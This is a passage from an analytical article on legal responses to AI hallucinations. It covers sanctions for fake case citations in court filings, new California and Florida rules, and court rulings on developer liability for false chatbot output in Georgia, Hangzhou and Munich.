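Texas could act against Pieces because the company had advertised a specific hallucination rate. Lawyers vouch for their work when they sign a court filing, and a judge who doubts a citation can look it up. Many courts first encountered AI hallucinations as invented citations in these filings.

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawyer for a man suing an airline filed a brief that relied on cases from ChatGPT. Neither the airline's lawyers nor the court could find seven of them, according to a summary in the English High Court's *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025). Judge Kevin Castel, of the federal trial court in Manhattan, ordered the lawyer to produce the cases. The lawyer asked ChatGPT to summarise them and filed the result. In June 2023 Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on the lawyers and their firm. They had broken a rule, much older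 than chatbots, that requires American lawyers to base their arguments on existing law or a serious case for changing it. Castel wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'", as Nadia Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*.

eDiscovery Today (2025) points to a similar ruling eight days before the famous *Mata* decision. The plaintiff in that earlier case had no lawyer, and the filing contained several fake citations.

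Castel attached one of the fake cases to his opinion, with the watermark "DO NOT CITE OR QUOTE AS LEGAL AUTHORITY". UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) recounts that Westlaw and Lexis, the main American legal databases, loaded its text anyway, with working links to other fake cases. Within days they had replaced the text with an image. Both companies now put a notice on decisions that discuss such citations, but neither uses the word "hallucination". Westlaw's notice refers to "unverified citations, likely generated by AI tools", and Lexis's new one to "unverifiable citations that may be invalid". The wording is sensible because an editor can establish that a citation matches no real case, but usually not how it got into the brief.

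Lawyers' filings reached judges before most other disputes about false AI output because a judge can act on a false statement made to the court without waiting for anybody to sue. Checking the statement also takes a few minutes and no expert witness, and the lawyer who signed the filing already owes the court a duty of accuracy. A plaintiff like Starbuck has to prove much more. Courts therefore became familiar with the word "hallucination" in cases where the company behind the chatbot was not a party and only the user could be held responsible.

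### What the best-known count includes

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, started a public database of these decisions in April 2025 to find out whether hallucinations were a real problem in court. The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content* reported 129 cases in 12 countries soon afterwards. Fortune (2026) reported 1,459 in May 2026, and a California legislative analysis cited 1,641 at the start of July. The total had reached 2,334 by November 23 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

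The total can only go up, so the quarterly figures show the trend better. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools for the decline.

The decline may be smaller than it looks. The total rose by 693 between early July and November 23, but the third and fourth quarters account for only 493 of those cases. The other 200 or so are presumably older decisions that Charlotin found late, and the recent quarters will probably gain late additions too. Rulings also come some time after the bad filings, so the figures reflect the AI tools of some months ago more than current ones.

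Charlotin's database includes decisions in which the court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material, and a few in which someone only alleged that AI was involved. It excludes passing mentions and fake citations with no connection to AI. It therefore misses invented cases that nobody noticed, or that a judge noticed and ignored. Its coverage is best in the United States, where court records are easier to search. Readers cannot calculate an error rate from the count, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepare with AI. Charlotin told Robert that there are not "that many cases, all things considered".

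Many of the database's entries rest on inference. In 50 entries covering decisions from the first half of November 2025, Charlotin names the AI tool in four and lists it as "implied" in 38, which seems to mean that the court inferred the use of AI from the mistakes. So a judge who calls a citation "hallucinated" is often making a finding that AI produced it, though a person could have invented it.

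Charlotin's entries also cover false quotations, real cases that the filing misdescribes, and repealed law. These subtler errors may be growing more important. In February 2026, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi observed that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). Matthew Lee, an English barrister who keeps a British list, sorts the errors into eight types. He thinks checking citations against a database will catch the first types, such as a wholly invented case, but not the later ones, such as a real case with a distorted holding. His list had reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases by the end of October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

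### The English judges' definition

The judiciary of England and Wales updated its official AI guidance for judges twice in 2025. Both versions include a glossary that defines AI hallucinations as "incorrect or misleading results that AI models generate". The glossary lists possible causes, including too little training data, the model's statistical nature and "incorrect assumptions made by the model", but does not mention choices by the developer, such as tests that reward guessing.

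The definition uses the same two adjectives as the Texas settlement with Pieces and is just as broad. An AI summary that gets a contract's date wrong by one day contains a hallucination under this definition, even if the program misread a smudged scan.

In April, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) used "hallucination" only in its glossary. Its main text warned that AI tools may make up cases, give misleading information about the law and make factual errors. The October version introduced nearly the same list with the statement that AI tools may "hallucinate". The new wording did not change anyone's duty, since the guidance kept the sentences that make judges personally responsible for material produced in their name and lawyers responsible for what they put before a court.

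The guidance is gentler on people without a lawyer. It acknowledges that a chatbot may be their only source of advice, that they can rarely check its answers, and that they may not know it makes mistakes. Judges should ask them what checks they made and tell them they are responsible for what they submit.

### How the phrase got into California law

California's judges already had their own advisory standard, Standard 10.80 of the state's standards of judicial administration. Under it, a judge who uses generative AI "should" take reasonable steps to correct "any erroneous or hallucinated output".

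Senate Bill 574 initially focused on lawyers and borrowed heavily from that standard. The version that legislators considered in July 2026 repeated most of the standard's list for attorneys, including duties to avoid discrimination and to remove "biased, offensive, or harmful content". The legislature dropped those two duties before the governor signed the bill on September 30. It kept "erroneous or hallucinated output" and changed "should" to "shall". It also added a duty to tell the court about the use of AI for every document submitted. For content provided to the public, attorneys still only have to consider disclosing their use of AI.

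The phrase is now in section 6068.1 of the Business and Professions Code, but the section is not yet in force. According to GovBuddy, most California bills take effect on January 1 of the following year unless they set another date or carry an urgency clause. SB 574 does neither, so it should take effect on January 1, 2027, and no court has had a chance to interpret the phrase.

The section lists nine kinds of "personal identifying information" in its definition clause, including driver's licence numbers, but does not define "hallucinated". Output that is hallucinated but not erroneous would have to be something like a true statement with no source. Suppose an attorney asks a program to summarise a witness's testimony, and the summary correctly adds that she lives in Fresno, though nobody mentioned it in the testimony. If the attorney cites the transcript for her address, the citation is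 wrong, so "erroneous" covers it. Lee's fifth type, a correct statement of law with an invented case attached, is an error for the same reason. Because attorneys have to give a source for nearly everything, very little output can be hallucinated without also being erroneous.

If a California judge borrowed the English definition, the two words would mean almost the same thing. The redundancy is clear in a practice note where the Federal Court of Australia warns that AI may refer users to non-existent authorities, whether "by reason of hallucinations or for any other reason". Because "any other reason" covers all other causes, "hallucinations" is only an example.

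### The stricter rule does without the word

SB 574 also amends section 128.7 of the Code of Civil Procedure, which governs what a signature on a court paper certifies. Under the new text, no paper filed in court may contain a citation that the responsible attorney "has not personally verified", whether or not the citation came from AI.

This rule is stricter than the duty to correct hallucinated output, which requires only reasonable steps. An attorney who runs every citation through a good automated checker may have taken reasonable steps, but has still broken this rule if the checker misses a false citation that the attorney never personally looked up.

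The amendment resembles a sentence in *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a September 2025 California appeal decision that the transit association APTA (2025) reprints. The judges told attorneys to both read and verify the cases they cite. The July version of SB 574 also required both, but the final text leaves out "read". The omission could matter because an attorney can confirm in seconds that a case exists and still miss an invented quotation from it. The general duty to verify the accuracy of AI output would cover the quotation, but only if it came from AI, and that duty requires only reasonable steps.

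Florida's Supreme Court amended its rules in late May 2026, also without using the word "hallucination". Filers must verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited", according to the UNC Law Library. This requirement covers both invented cases and inaccurate citations.

| Text | Whom it covers | Is "hallucinate" in it? | What it demands |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English judicial guidance | Judges, with a reminder for lawyers | Yes, defined | Check AI information before using it |
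| Standard 10.80 | California judges | Yes, undefined | Should take reasonable steps to correct output |
| SB 574, section 6068.1 | California attorneys | Yes, undefined | Must take reasonable steps to correct output |
| SB 574, section 128.7 | California attorneys | No | No citation the attorney has not personally verified |
| Florida rule | People filing in Florida courts | No | Authorities must exist and be accurately cited |

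Under Section 128.7, a court may sanction the attorney and normally has to hold the law firm jointly responsible, but it may not fine a client for the attorney's breach of the citation rule. The attorney has 21 days to withdraw or correct the paper before the court can impose sanctions under this section, so these sanctions fall mainly on those who refuse to fix a mistake after someone points it out.

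The bill does much less about people who represent themselves, who make up about 60 percent of the American cases in Charlotin's database, by the UNC Law Library's count. Section 6068.1 applies only to attorneys. The citation rule refers to what "an attorney responsible for submitting the pleading" has verified, and self-represented people have no such attorney. A judge would have to rely on the older part of section 128.7, under which anyone who signs a court filing certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a basis in law.

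### The committee's explanation

The word legislators enacted explained the problem less well than an analysis they already had. In July 2026, staff of the California Assembly's privacy committee described how a model generates text one token at a time, using the example of a brief in which 21 of 23 quotations were fabricated. They wrote that the model "was doing precisely what it was designed to do". The fake quotations were predictions that resembled the real ones in its training data.

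On this account nothing malfunctioned, so "hallucination", a word for a failure of perception, fits poorly. The committee staff nonetheless referred a few lines later to the "tendency of GenAI systems to hallucinate".

The committee staff used the explanation to argue that lawyers should not trust a general-purpose chatbot unsupervised. It supports that conclusion well, but it could equally support a rule for developers, because a product that invents quotations by working as its designers intended raises questions about the design. SB 574 places no duty on developers, probably because the bill concerns the conduct of attorneys and arbitrators, not because of the vocabulary. The staff avoided the "hallucination" metaphor in the passage that mattered most and still recommended nothing for the companies. The word may make the omission easier to overlook, but the analysis contains no evidence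 that the word caused it.

### Blaming the chatbot in court

*Ayinde* shows fairly precisely how far lawyers can excuse fake case citations by telling a judge that AI made them up. The High Court heard the two cases together in May 2025.

In one case, a trainee barrister had cited five cases that do not exist on behalf of a homeless man who wanted Haringey council to house him. When the council's solicitor asked for copies, the trainee drafted a reply that dismissed the problem as "cosmetic errors". She denied having used AI for the research. A judge had earlier ordered her and the law centre that instructed her to pay £2,000 each.

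In the other case, a solicitor acting in an £89.4 million claim against a Qatari bank relied on research that his client had done with AI tools and search engines. Of 45 citations the court examined, 18 were to cases that do not exist. One fake decision was attributed to the judge who was reading the papers.

Dame Victoria Sharp and Mr Justice Johnson ruled that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources. They compared this with a lawyer's responsibility for a trainee's work or for something found on the internet. On that comparison, it makes no difference whether a chatbot's error is called a hallucination, a guess or a lie, just as a solicitor remains responsible for a trainee's mistake whatever the reason for it.

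The excuse does matter for the most serious charge, contempt of court, which can bring up to two years in prison. Contempt requires that the lawyer knew the material was false or did not honestly believe it was true, so carelessness is not enough. The solicitor plainly had not realised that the cases were fake, so the judges found no basis for contempt proceedings against him. The barrister was in a worse position because she denied using AI. The judges reasoned that either she had invented the cases herself or she had used AI and her denial was untrue, and that both would be contempt. They found that the threshold for proceedings was met but decided against starting them, partly because she was so junior. They referred both lawyers to their regulators.

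A lawyer who admits that a chatbot invented the cases can escape a finding of deceit but not one of carelessness, which is enough for a costs order or a referral. Honest ignorance helps the lawyer, whatever the error is called. The two judges themselves wrote "fake" and "false", and used "hallucination" only when quoting others. Lee reports in *AI Hallucinations and the Discipline of Legal Authority* that Sharp used the word in a lecture the same year, but immediately explained it as fake cases and fake quotations, and added that courts can hold those who misuse the technology to account.

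American judges have been at least as unreceptive. In *Noland*, the case with the 21 fabricated quotations, the court fined the attorney $10,000. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a federal case in California, a court-appointed official pointed out two suspicious citations in a brief. The lawyers removed them but resubmitted the brief with about half a dozen AI errors still in it. He found that they had acted in a way "tantamount to bad faith" (quoted in Plaintiff Magazine's *AI in the courts*) and ordered them to pay money. He also imposed sanctions on their client's case, which penalized the person with the least control over the research.

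In a New York appeal, *LeTennier*, a lawyer whose papers contained 23 fake citations argued that 90 percent of the citations were accurate. The court was not persuaded and imposed a $5,000 sanction for the fake citations, according to the New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage*. A lawyer vouches for each citation separately, unlike a software company that might advertise a 90 percent success rate. The lawyer had also submitted many of the fake citations after learning of the problem.

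Courts seem to give more weight to repeated offenses than to anything about the technology. In April 2026, the Alabama Supreme Court sanctioned a lawyer who had promised to stop citing made-up cases, then did it again in his next sentence, Scientific American reports. Other 2026 penalties go beyond money. A federal judge in Massachusetts barred a California attorney from a case and ordered costs of up to $10,000 over "inaccurate and fictitious" citations, according to Law360.

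### Did the word soften anything?

Some judges have disagreed about the term "hallucination". Lee quotes an Australian federal judge, Wheatley, who wrote in *JML Rose v Jorgensen* in August 2025 that "hallucinations" "seeks to legitimise" the use of AI. She preferred "fabricated, fictional, false, fake". A month later, the *Noland* judges called the word "particularly apt" and wrote that "AI hallucinates facts and law to an attorney, who takes them as real".

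The *Noland* description uses the metaphor oddly, since people do not hallucinate to somebody else. It also makes the attorney sound like the one who was deceived, as critics of the word would expect. Yet the same judges imposed a fine that the California press called historic. The case shows that a court can accept the metaphor wholeheartedly and still hold the person who signed fully responsible. One case cannot show that the word had no influence, because nobody knows what the fine would have been if the court had used a different word.

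The 50 entries from November 2025 offer a rough further test. Charlotin's database files all of them under the heading of hallucination, so if the label governed how judges assigned blame, lawyers and self-represented people should fare similarly. They did not:

| Who relied on the material | Entries | No recorded consequence, or a warning | Something more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-represented person | 29 | 26 | 3 |
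| Lawyer | 19 | 6 | 13 |

The other two entries concern an expert witness in Germany, who lost his entire fee, and a judge in Colombia, whose order a higher court quashed. For lawyers, "something more" included formal admonishments, orders to explain themselves, and up to $28,000 in fines and costs. Two weeks of decisions from many countries are a small and mixed sample, and some judges may have imposed penalties later. Still, the difference is large and corresponds to the duty each person owed the court.

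Newspapers can choose their verbs more freely. When New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer over a murder appeal, The Jerusalem Post ran the headline *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*, but the social media version began "ChatGPT invented fake police testimony". A reader who saw only the second might blame the program, although the court fined the lawyer.

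The term "hallucination" has therefore done little to reduce lawyers' responsibility, and its spread may have increased it, because ignoring a danger looks more careless once the danger has a familiar name. After three years of headlines, hardly any lawyer can claim not to have known that chatbots invent cases. In *Ayinde*, the judges described the risks as "now well known" and went through the warnings that professional bodies had issued since 2023, one of which explains the term.

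That reasoning is much less fair to people without lawyers, who may never have read a warning. It also doesn't apply to the companies that supply the chatbots. Courts have had to decide in other cases whether those companies are responsible for false statements.

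## Three courts on who answers for a chatbot's false statement

Between May 2025 and May 2026, judges in the United States, China and Germany ruled on claims against companies whose AI products had generated false text. OpenAI won in Georgia, a Chinese developer won in Hangzhou, and Google lost in Munich. The plaintiffs sought quite different things, which explains the outcomes better than the judges' views of chatbots do.

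### Walters v. OpenAI

In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise the complaint in a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun rights group. After several failed attempts, he got a summary in which the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzling the foundation's money. Walters was not a party to the lawsuit, and nobody had accused him of anything. ChatGPT also generated the text of a complaint, which the law firm Ballard Spahr's note on the case, *Judge Denies Motion to Dismiss AI Defamation Suit* (2024), calls "completely fabricated".

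Riehl's background and conduct weakened Walters's defamation claim. According to Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, Riehl sat on the foundation's board, knew that chatbots invent things, and realized within 90 minutes that ChatGPT had invented the accusation. He did not publish it.

Walters sued OpenAI in June 2023. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) describes the suit as apparently the first to allege that a chatbot had produced defamatory content. After a judge refused to dismiss it in January 2024, OpenAI asked for summary judgment, which a court grants without a trial when the evidence leaves a jury nothing to decide. OpenAI began the account of the facts in its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) with a heading that calls Walters "a Nationally Known Public Figure", because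 a public figure has to prove actual malice.

Walters begins *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* by stating that OpenAI "published" the false statements and "claimed" he was a defendant in a case that does not exist. Critics of human-like language for AI recommend this phrasing, which makes the company the subject of the verb, but Walters still lost.

Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI on May 19, 2025. She gave three reasons, and any one of them would have been enough.

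The first concerned whether a reasonable reader would take the text as fact, since a statement is defamatory only if one would. Cason considered "a reasonable user like Riehl", who had seen ChatGPT invent things before and had read its warnings. OpenAI told users in its terms to "evaluate Output for accuracy", as noted in a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank that approves of the ruling. The version Riehl was using had a data cutoff earlier than the lawsuit he was asking about. An expert for OpenAI testified that the output contained "clear warnings, contradictions and other red flags", according to the ABA Journal.

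This reasoning depends heavily on Riehl's own experience of false answers. If the same text had reached a neighbour of Walters who had never used a chatbot, the warnings would still have been on the screen, but the neighbour would have had no such experience. Goldman, a law professor who thought the suit was terrible, still sees a problem, writing that if a disclaimer is enough to defeat a claim, there is no point in anyone bringing this kind of case.

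Cason's second reason was that Walters had not shown negligence. His lawyer had argued that a prudent man would not "unleash a system on the public that makes up random false statements". Cason replied that a publisher is not negligent merely because it knows it can make a mistake. Negligence means taking less care than others in the same business would, and Walters had offered no evidence of what that care would involve. If knowing about the errors were enough, she reasoned, a developer would be strictly liable for every mistake its language model made, no matter how careful the developer had been.

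As a public figure, Walters also had to prove actual malice. OpenAI's expert testified that the company's efforts to reduce hallucination were "industry-leading", and Walters did not rebut this. He also had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known the output Riehl received "would probably be false".

Her third reason was that Walters had conceded in his deposition that he suffered no actual damages. Georgia law also barred punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction.

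The ruling on fault is narrower than it looks, because much of it rests on Walters's failure to produce evidence. OpenAI's researchers published their account of why models guess in September 2025, four months too late for him to use. A plaintiff today could name a precaution and ask why the company did not take it. But as Goldman points out, OpenAI is so large that it more or less sets the industry standard it has to meet.

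The phrase "would probably be false" may also protect developers less than it seems to. Suppose a hypothetical chatbot gives a million answers, of which 20,000 contain something false. Nobody at the company has reason to think that any given answer is false, since 98 percent of them are fine. But suppose 1,000 of the answers purport to summarise a court document that the model has never had access to, and 900 of those are made up. An engineer who knew that rate would know that such a summary was probably false before anyone read it. Riehl seems to have asked for a summary of this kind. The developer's own test records, if they exist, would settle the point, and plaintiffs will presumably start asking for them.

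The term "hallucination" helped OpenAI in this case. Gibson Dunn, which defended the company, credits the win partly to the fact that OpenAI "meticulously warns users of the risks of hallucination". Walters cited the same warnings as evidence of carelessness. Cason treated hallucination as a known and disclosed limit of the product, which counted in OpenAI's favor both because it had warned the reader and because it had worked on the problem.

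### Hangzhou: a promise of 100,000 yuan

In 2025 a man asked a Chinese chatbot about university admissions and got wrong information about a campus. He tried to correct it, but the chatbot kept repeating the mistake. It then generated a promise to pay him 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) if the information was wrong, and suggested that he take the matter to the Hangzhou Internet Court.

He did. He asked for 9,999 yuan, arguing that the answers had misled him and that the promise bound the company.

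The court rejected the whole claim, and neither side appealed. The court has released a summary but not the judgment, and CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026), written by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, is based on that summary. Ivy Liang of the law firm Gowling WLG dates the ruling to January 2026, but the court's announcement of December 29, 2025 already described the judgment as in effect, so the decision must have come shortly before that.

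The judges reasoned that the chatbot could not make a promise of its own because software is not a legal person in China. They found that the company had not made the promise through the chatbot either, since the chatbot was not its agent, representative or messenger, and nothing showed the company had set it up to offer compensation. They added that a user could not reasonably rely on such a promise because the output of these systems is inherently uncertain.

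The middle step has limits. A shop that configures its chatbot to offer refunds has decided to offer refunds, and on this reasoning it would probably have to honour them. The last step is more awkward, because the more a company's product is known to be unreliable, the less reasonable it is to rely on it.

The other main issue was whether the chatbot was a product, which would have meant strict liability, or a service, which meant the user had to prove fault. The judges decided it was a service. Chinese regulations already use the term "generative artificial intelligence service", and the judges thought these systems lack the standardised, stable qualities that an inspector can check in a product. They also worried that strict liability would hold back innovation.

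The argument about inspection is the weaker one. Hospitals in Texas were buying software based on an advertised hallucination rate, and British reviewers counted major hallucinations in a medical tool by hand. Measuring such rates is expensive and people disagree about the definitions, but it can be done. The concern about innovation reflects a policy choice that legislators in other countries could make differently. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji, the advocates at EPIC who want chatbots treated as products, are asking for the opposite choice.

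After settling on a fault standard, the judges asked what care the company owed. They set a strict duty to review for illegal and harmful content. For content that is merely inaccurate, Chinese rules require effective measures to improve accuracy but not correct answers, since a developer cannot check every reply to every possible question. A developer must also warn users conspicuously that answers may be wrong, with stronger warnings where safety or property is at stake. It must use industry-standard technical measures, or better ones if it offers medical advice, counselling or emotional companionship.

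The judges found no fault by the developer, which had put notices on its welcome page, in its user agreement and in the interface, and had shown that it used several layers of safeguards.

Here the court used "hallucination" to justify a duty. Because everyone expects some false answers, the company has to warn about them and work to reduce them, and once it has done both, it is not responsible for those that remain. This rule requires more of developers than a disclaimer alone. Its weakness is that a developer need only match the market's average reliability. If nearly all developers tune their models on tests that reward guessing, a model that guesses would meet that standard.

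It is also unclear how far the leniency extends. The King & Wood Mallesons lawyers stress that the user had suffered no actual harm, and they leave open what a court would do if a false answer led to a death. A false accusation of fraud is even harder to place in this scheme, because it is inaccurate and may well be illegal too.

### Munich: whose statement is an AI Overview?

AI Overviews are summaries that Google generates and shows with search results. In January 2026, people who searched for a Munich publishing house and the German word for "scam" got an overview that began "Yes" and reported dubious business practices. Google's autocomplete had suggested the second search term, which Google did not dispute. The overviews linked the publisher and its subsidiary to companies that run subscription traps, and one overview included the accusation that the publisher billed people after phone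 calls that never took place. Both overviews cited, as their first source, a law firm's article that does not mention the publishers.

The publishers complained by letter and email on February 2. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and pointed them to an online form, which they filled in. A search on February 10 still returned similar text. On February 24 Google asked for more information. By the time of the hearing in April the overviews had changed, and some now included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious firm.

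The Munich Regional Court I (LG München I, 2026) issued an injunction on May 28, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The publishers had asked for an order to stop, not damages. Under German law, a person can demand that someone stop infringing their rights whether or not anyone was careless, while a claim for damages normally requires fault. So the questions about reasonable procedures and states of mind that decided *Walters* did not come up.

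The main dispute was whether Google was a direct or an indirect infringer. Under German law, a direct infringer makes the statement and an indirect one helps spread it. In 2018 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, classed search engines as indirect infringers. They have to act only when somebody tells them of an obvious violation, because the internet would be unusable without search engines, which cannot investigate every page they link to. Google wanted the same treatment for AI Overviews.

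The judges refused, for several reasons.

- The overviews did more than list results. They answered the question in their own words and arranged the material under headings such as typical scams and what to do about them, which no source had used.
- Above all, they contained accusations that appeared in none of the linked pages.
- Google introduced the system and is the only one with influence over its algorithms. It could have compared the overview with its sources without contacting anybody, and did not do so even after the publishers complained.
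- People can manage without AI Overviews, since ordinary links already make the mass of information usable.
- If Google were liable only for obvious violations, the publishers would have nobody to sue. The owners of the linked pages never made the accusations.

The last point seems to me the hardest to answer.

Google also lost an argument based on a 2013 case about autocomplete. The Federal Court of Justice had held it responsible in principle for its search suggestions, but generally only once it knew of the problem. The Munich judges thought an overview goes further than a suggestion because it answers a question, while a suggestion only completes one. They did not decide whether a company should have to check an overview before anyone complains, since these publishers had complained twice.

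At the hearing Google argued that users know they should not blindly trust AI-generated information and can follow the links to check it. The judges accepted that this might be true but said it made no difference. German press law already protects people from a damning front-page headline that the article inside corrects, because many readers look only at the front page. An overview can likewise be understood on its own, and these contained no hint that they might be unreliable. The judges added that overviews would have little point if everybody treated them as unreliable and checked every link.

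Some evidence suggests that checking would not work very well anyway. The start-up Oumi found that 91 percent of AI Overviews were correct with Google's Gemini 3 model, but that the linked sources did not back up 56 percent of those correct answers, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026).

The judgment treated some of the accusations as opinions, which German law protects even when they are unfounded. But the judges gave these opinions less weight because an algorithm had produced them and they were not any person's conviction. Google therefore received less free-speech protection than it would have if the court had treated the machine as a speaker with opinions. Unpredictable output had helped the company in the Hangzhou case, but here it counted against Google. Google said that its system had since been updated and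 no longer displayed the text. The judges answered that, given how the algorithms work, nobody could rule out the same accusations appearing again, so the danger persisted and the publishers still needed an order.

Google did win on two points. The judges did not think a claim of working with a debt collector was damaging enough to require Google to prove it, and the publishers had not disproved it. Another accusation did not appear in the overviews, and at most a reader might infer it.

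The judges wrote about untrue statements of fact and asked who had made them. The term "hallucination" plays no part in their reasoning, though it appears in comments on the case. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026), for example, quotes a German advertising specialist who says that a company that adds "some hallucinations" to other people's content is accountable for the answer. The specialist uses the word only as a label for the false parts.

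### Where the Munich case stands

The ruling is not final. Google first said it was reviewing the decision, and The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable* (2026) then reported that the company planned to appeal. Google said the case concerned "specific and narrow errors", not how AI Overviews display web content in general. No appeal decision seems to have been reported as of early December 2026.

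An appeal would go to Munich's higher regional court. Because this is a preliminary injunction proceeding, German procedure does not allow a further appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. That court could consider the dispute only if the parties fought a full lawsuit afterwards.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice may reach the issue sooner through another case. Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* lists three other German rulings. In September 2025, a Frankfurt court accepted that a company could be liable for an AI Overview under competition law, but dismissed the case because the overview was not false. The same month, a Hamburg court applied personality rights to a statement a chatbot had made up. In May 2026, a court in Hamm found a similar duty in unfair-competition law and allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

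It may be too early to call this convergence, as Vetrugno does. Days after the Munich ruling, a Berlin court decided a trademark and competition case over AI-generated content about imitation perfumes (LG Berlin II, 2026). Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) presents the two decisions together as part of an emerging debate.

### Does a known error rate excuse the company or convict it?

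| | Georgia | Hangzhou | Munich |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the plaintiff wanted | Damages for defamation | 9,999 yuan | An order to stop |
| Did he have to prove fault? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Who read the false text | One journalist, who doubted it | The plaintiff | Anyone who ran the search |
| Warnings | Repeated, and the reader knew them | Several, in prominent places | None in the overview itself |
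| Result | OpenAI won | The developer won | Google lost |

A lawyer for a developer can read the first two columns as advice to warn people that the system makes things up, use the best available methods to reduce this, and keep records of both. AEI welcomes this outcome because it rewards companies for taking care. On this reading, public discussion of hallucination protects developers, because the better known the problem is, the harder it is for a user to claim to have been fooled.

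A plaintiff's lawyer would argue from the same facts that the harm was foreseeable. Suppose a developer's tests show that one in 10,000 answers about named people contains a false accusation of a crime, and that users ask 50 million such questions a month. The developer can expect about 5,000 false accusations a month. It does not know who will be accused, but a brewery that knows one bottle in 10,000 will explode does not know which customers will be injured either, and nobody would accept that as a defence.

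Cason's ruling does not really conflict with this. She applied the ordinary rule that foreseeing errors is not enough for negligence. A plaintiff must also show that a reasonable company would have done something about them, and 5,000 accusations a month would justify a fairly expensive precaution. The number strengthens the negligence claim but is not enough to prove it. It may not help prove actual malice at all, since that test concerns what people at the company believed about the particular statement.

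Another problem with warnings is that they reach the chatbot's user rather than the person its false statement harms. A warning on a medicine can protect its maker against a claim by a patient who ignored it, but it gives much less protection against a claim by a cyclist whom the drowsy patient runs over. Walters and the Munich publishers were in the cyclist's position, since none of them had agreed to terms of use or seen a disclaimer. In defamation, a warning to the reader can still help the company, but only indirectly, by making the reader less likely to believe the accusation.

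How much a disclaimer should lower a reader's confidence in an accusation depends on how accurate the system is. If an overview is right 91 percent of the time, a sensible reader who knows this should still think that an accusation in it is probably true. That figure comes from general questions, and overviews may well be less accurate about accusations. A disclaimer on a product that is usually right leaves most of the damage in place. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, thinks that the assumption behind *Walters* may become harder to sustain as people come to trust AI and use it at work without checking. OpenAI's successful defence would then weaken as its product improved.

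Tedone, a London lawyer, doubts that Walters would have done better in England. A claimant there must show serious harm to his reputation, which is unlikely when the only reader did not believe the story. She expects the real tests to come from cases where people relied on the output or spread it.

Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* also argues that *Walters* rests on narrow grounds. It describes cases as harder when the user did not know about hallucinations, someone republished the falsehood to millions, or the company ignored repeated warnings.

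Repeated warnings deserve the most attention. Before anyone complains, the company knows only that some answers will be false. Once it receives a letter like the Munich publishers', it knows of a specific false statement about a specific person, and saying that chatbots hallucinate in general no longer describes what it knows. The question is then how quickly it acted, and replying that the email address does not accept complaints is a poor answer in any country.

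### Senator Blackburn and the Gemma model

Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, complained about the word "hallucination" itself in October 2025. At a Senate hearing, she raised Starbuck's lawsuit with a Google executive, who replied that hallucinations were a known issue and that Google was working hard to mitigate them. The next day she wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, about Gemma, a Google model that developers can download and build on.

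Someone had asked Gemma whether Blackburn had ever been accused of rape. The model generated a false story about a state trooper and a 1987 election campaign, with links that led to error pages or unrelated articles. No such accusation exists, and she did not run for the state senate until 1998. Blackburn wrote that the answer was "not a harmless 'hallucination'" but an act of defamation by a Google-owned model.

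Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website where people could try it out, but kept it available to developers. Google said it had never meant Gemma to be a consumer tool or to answer factual questions.

Like critics such as Hicks and colleagues, Blackburn objected that "hallucination" makes a wrong done to somebody sound like a symptom. Her letter also shows that a company gains little from the word when the victim is a specific, powerful person. Google shifted from explaining the nature of language models to explaining who was supposed to use this one. The second argument is better in principle, because people expect different things of a model sold to engineers as a component, but it is harder to make for a model that Google had put on a public website with a box to type questions into.

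Blackburn did not sue, so no judge has considered whether Google "published" the story. Google could remove Gemma from its website, but anyone who had already downloaded the model could keep generating such stories. An injunction like the one in Munich would not apply to those copies.

### Wolf River and Starbuck

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, brought the American case most like the one in Munich. It sued Google in March 2025 over an AI Overview that falsely stated that the state's attorney general was suing the company for deceptive sales practices. Wolf River says customers cancelled contracts as a result and is seeking at least $110 million.

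Wolf River has most of what Walters lacked. The readers were ordinary people looking up a contractor, some of them apparently believed what they read, and the company can point to lost business. If the court doesn't consider Wolf River a public figure, the company would probably have to show only negligence. It would still have to answer Cason's question of what a reasonable company would have done. The Munich judges suggested an answer, which is to compare the overview with the pages it cites.

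Google moved the case to federal court, and Wolf River asked in July 2025 to have it sent back. That request was still pending when Michael Lambert described the case for the law firm Haynes Boone in *Defamation in the AI Age*. No court seems to have ruled yet on whether the overview was defamatory.

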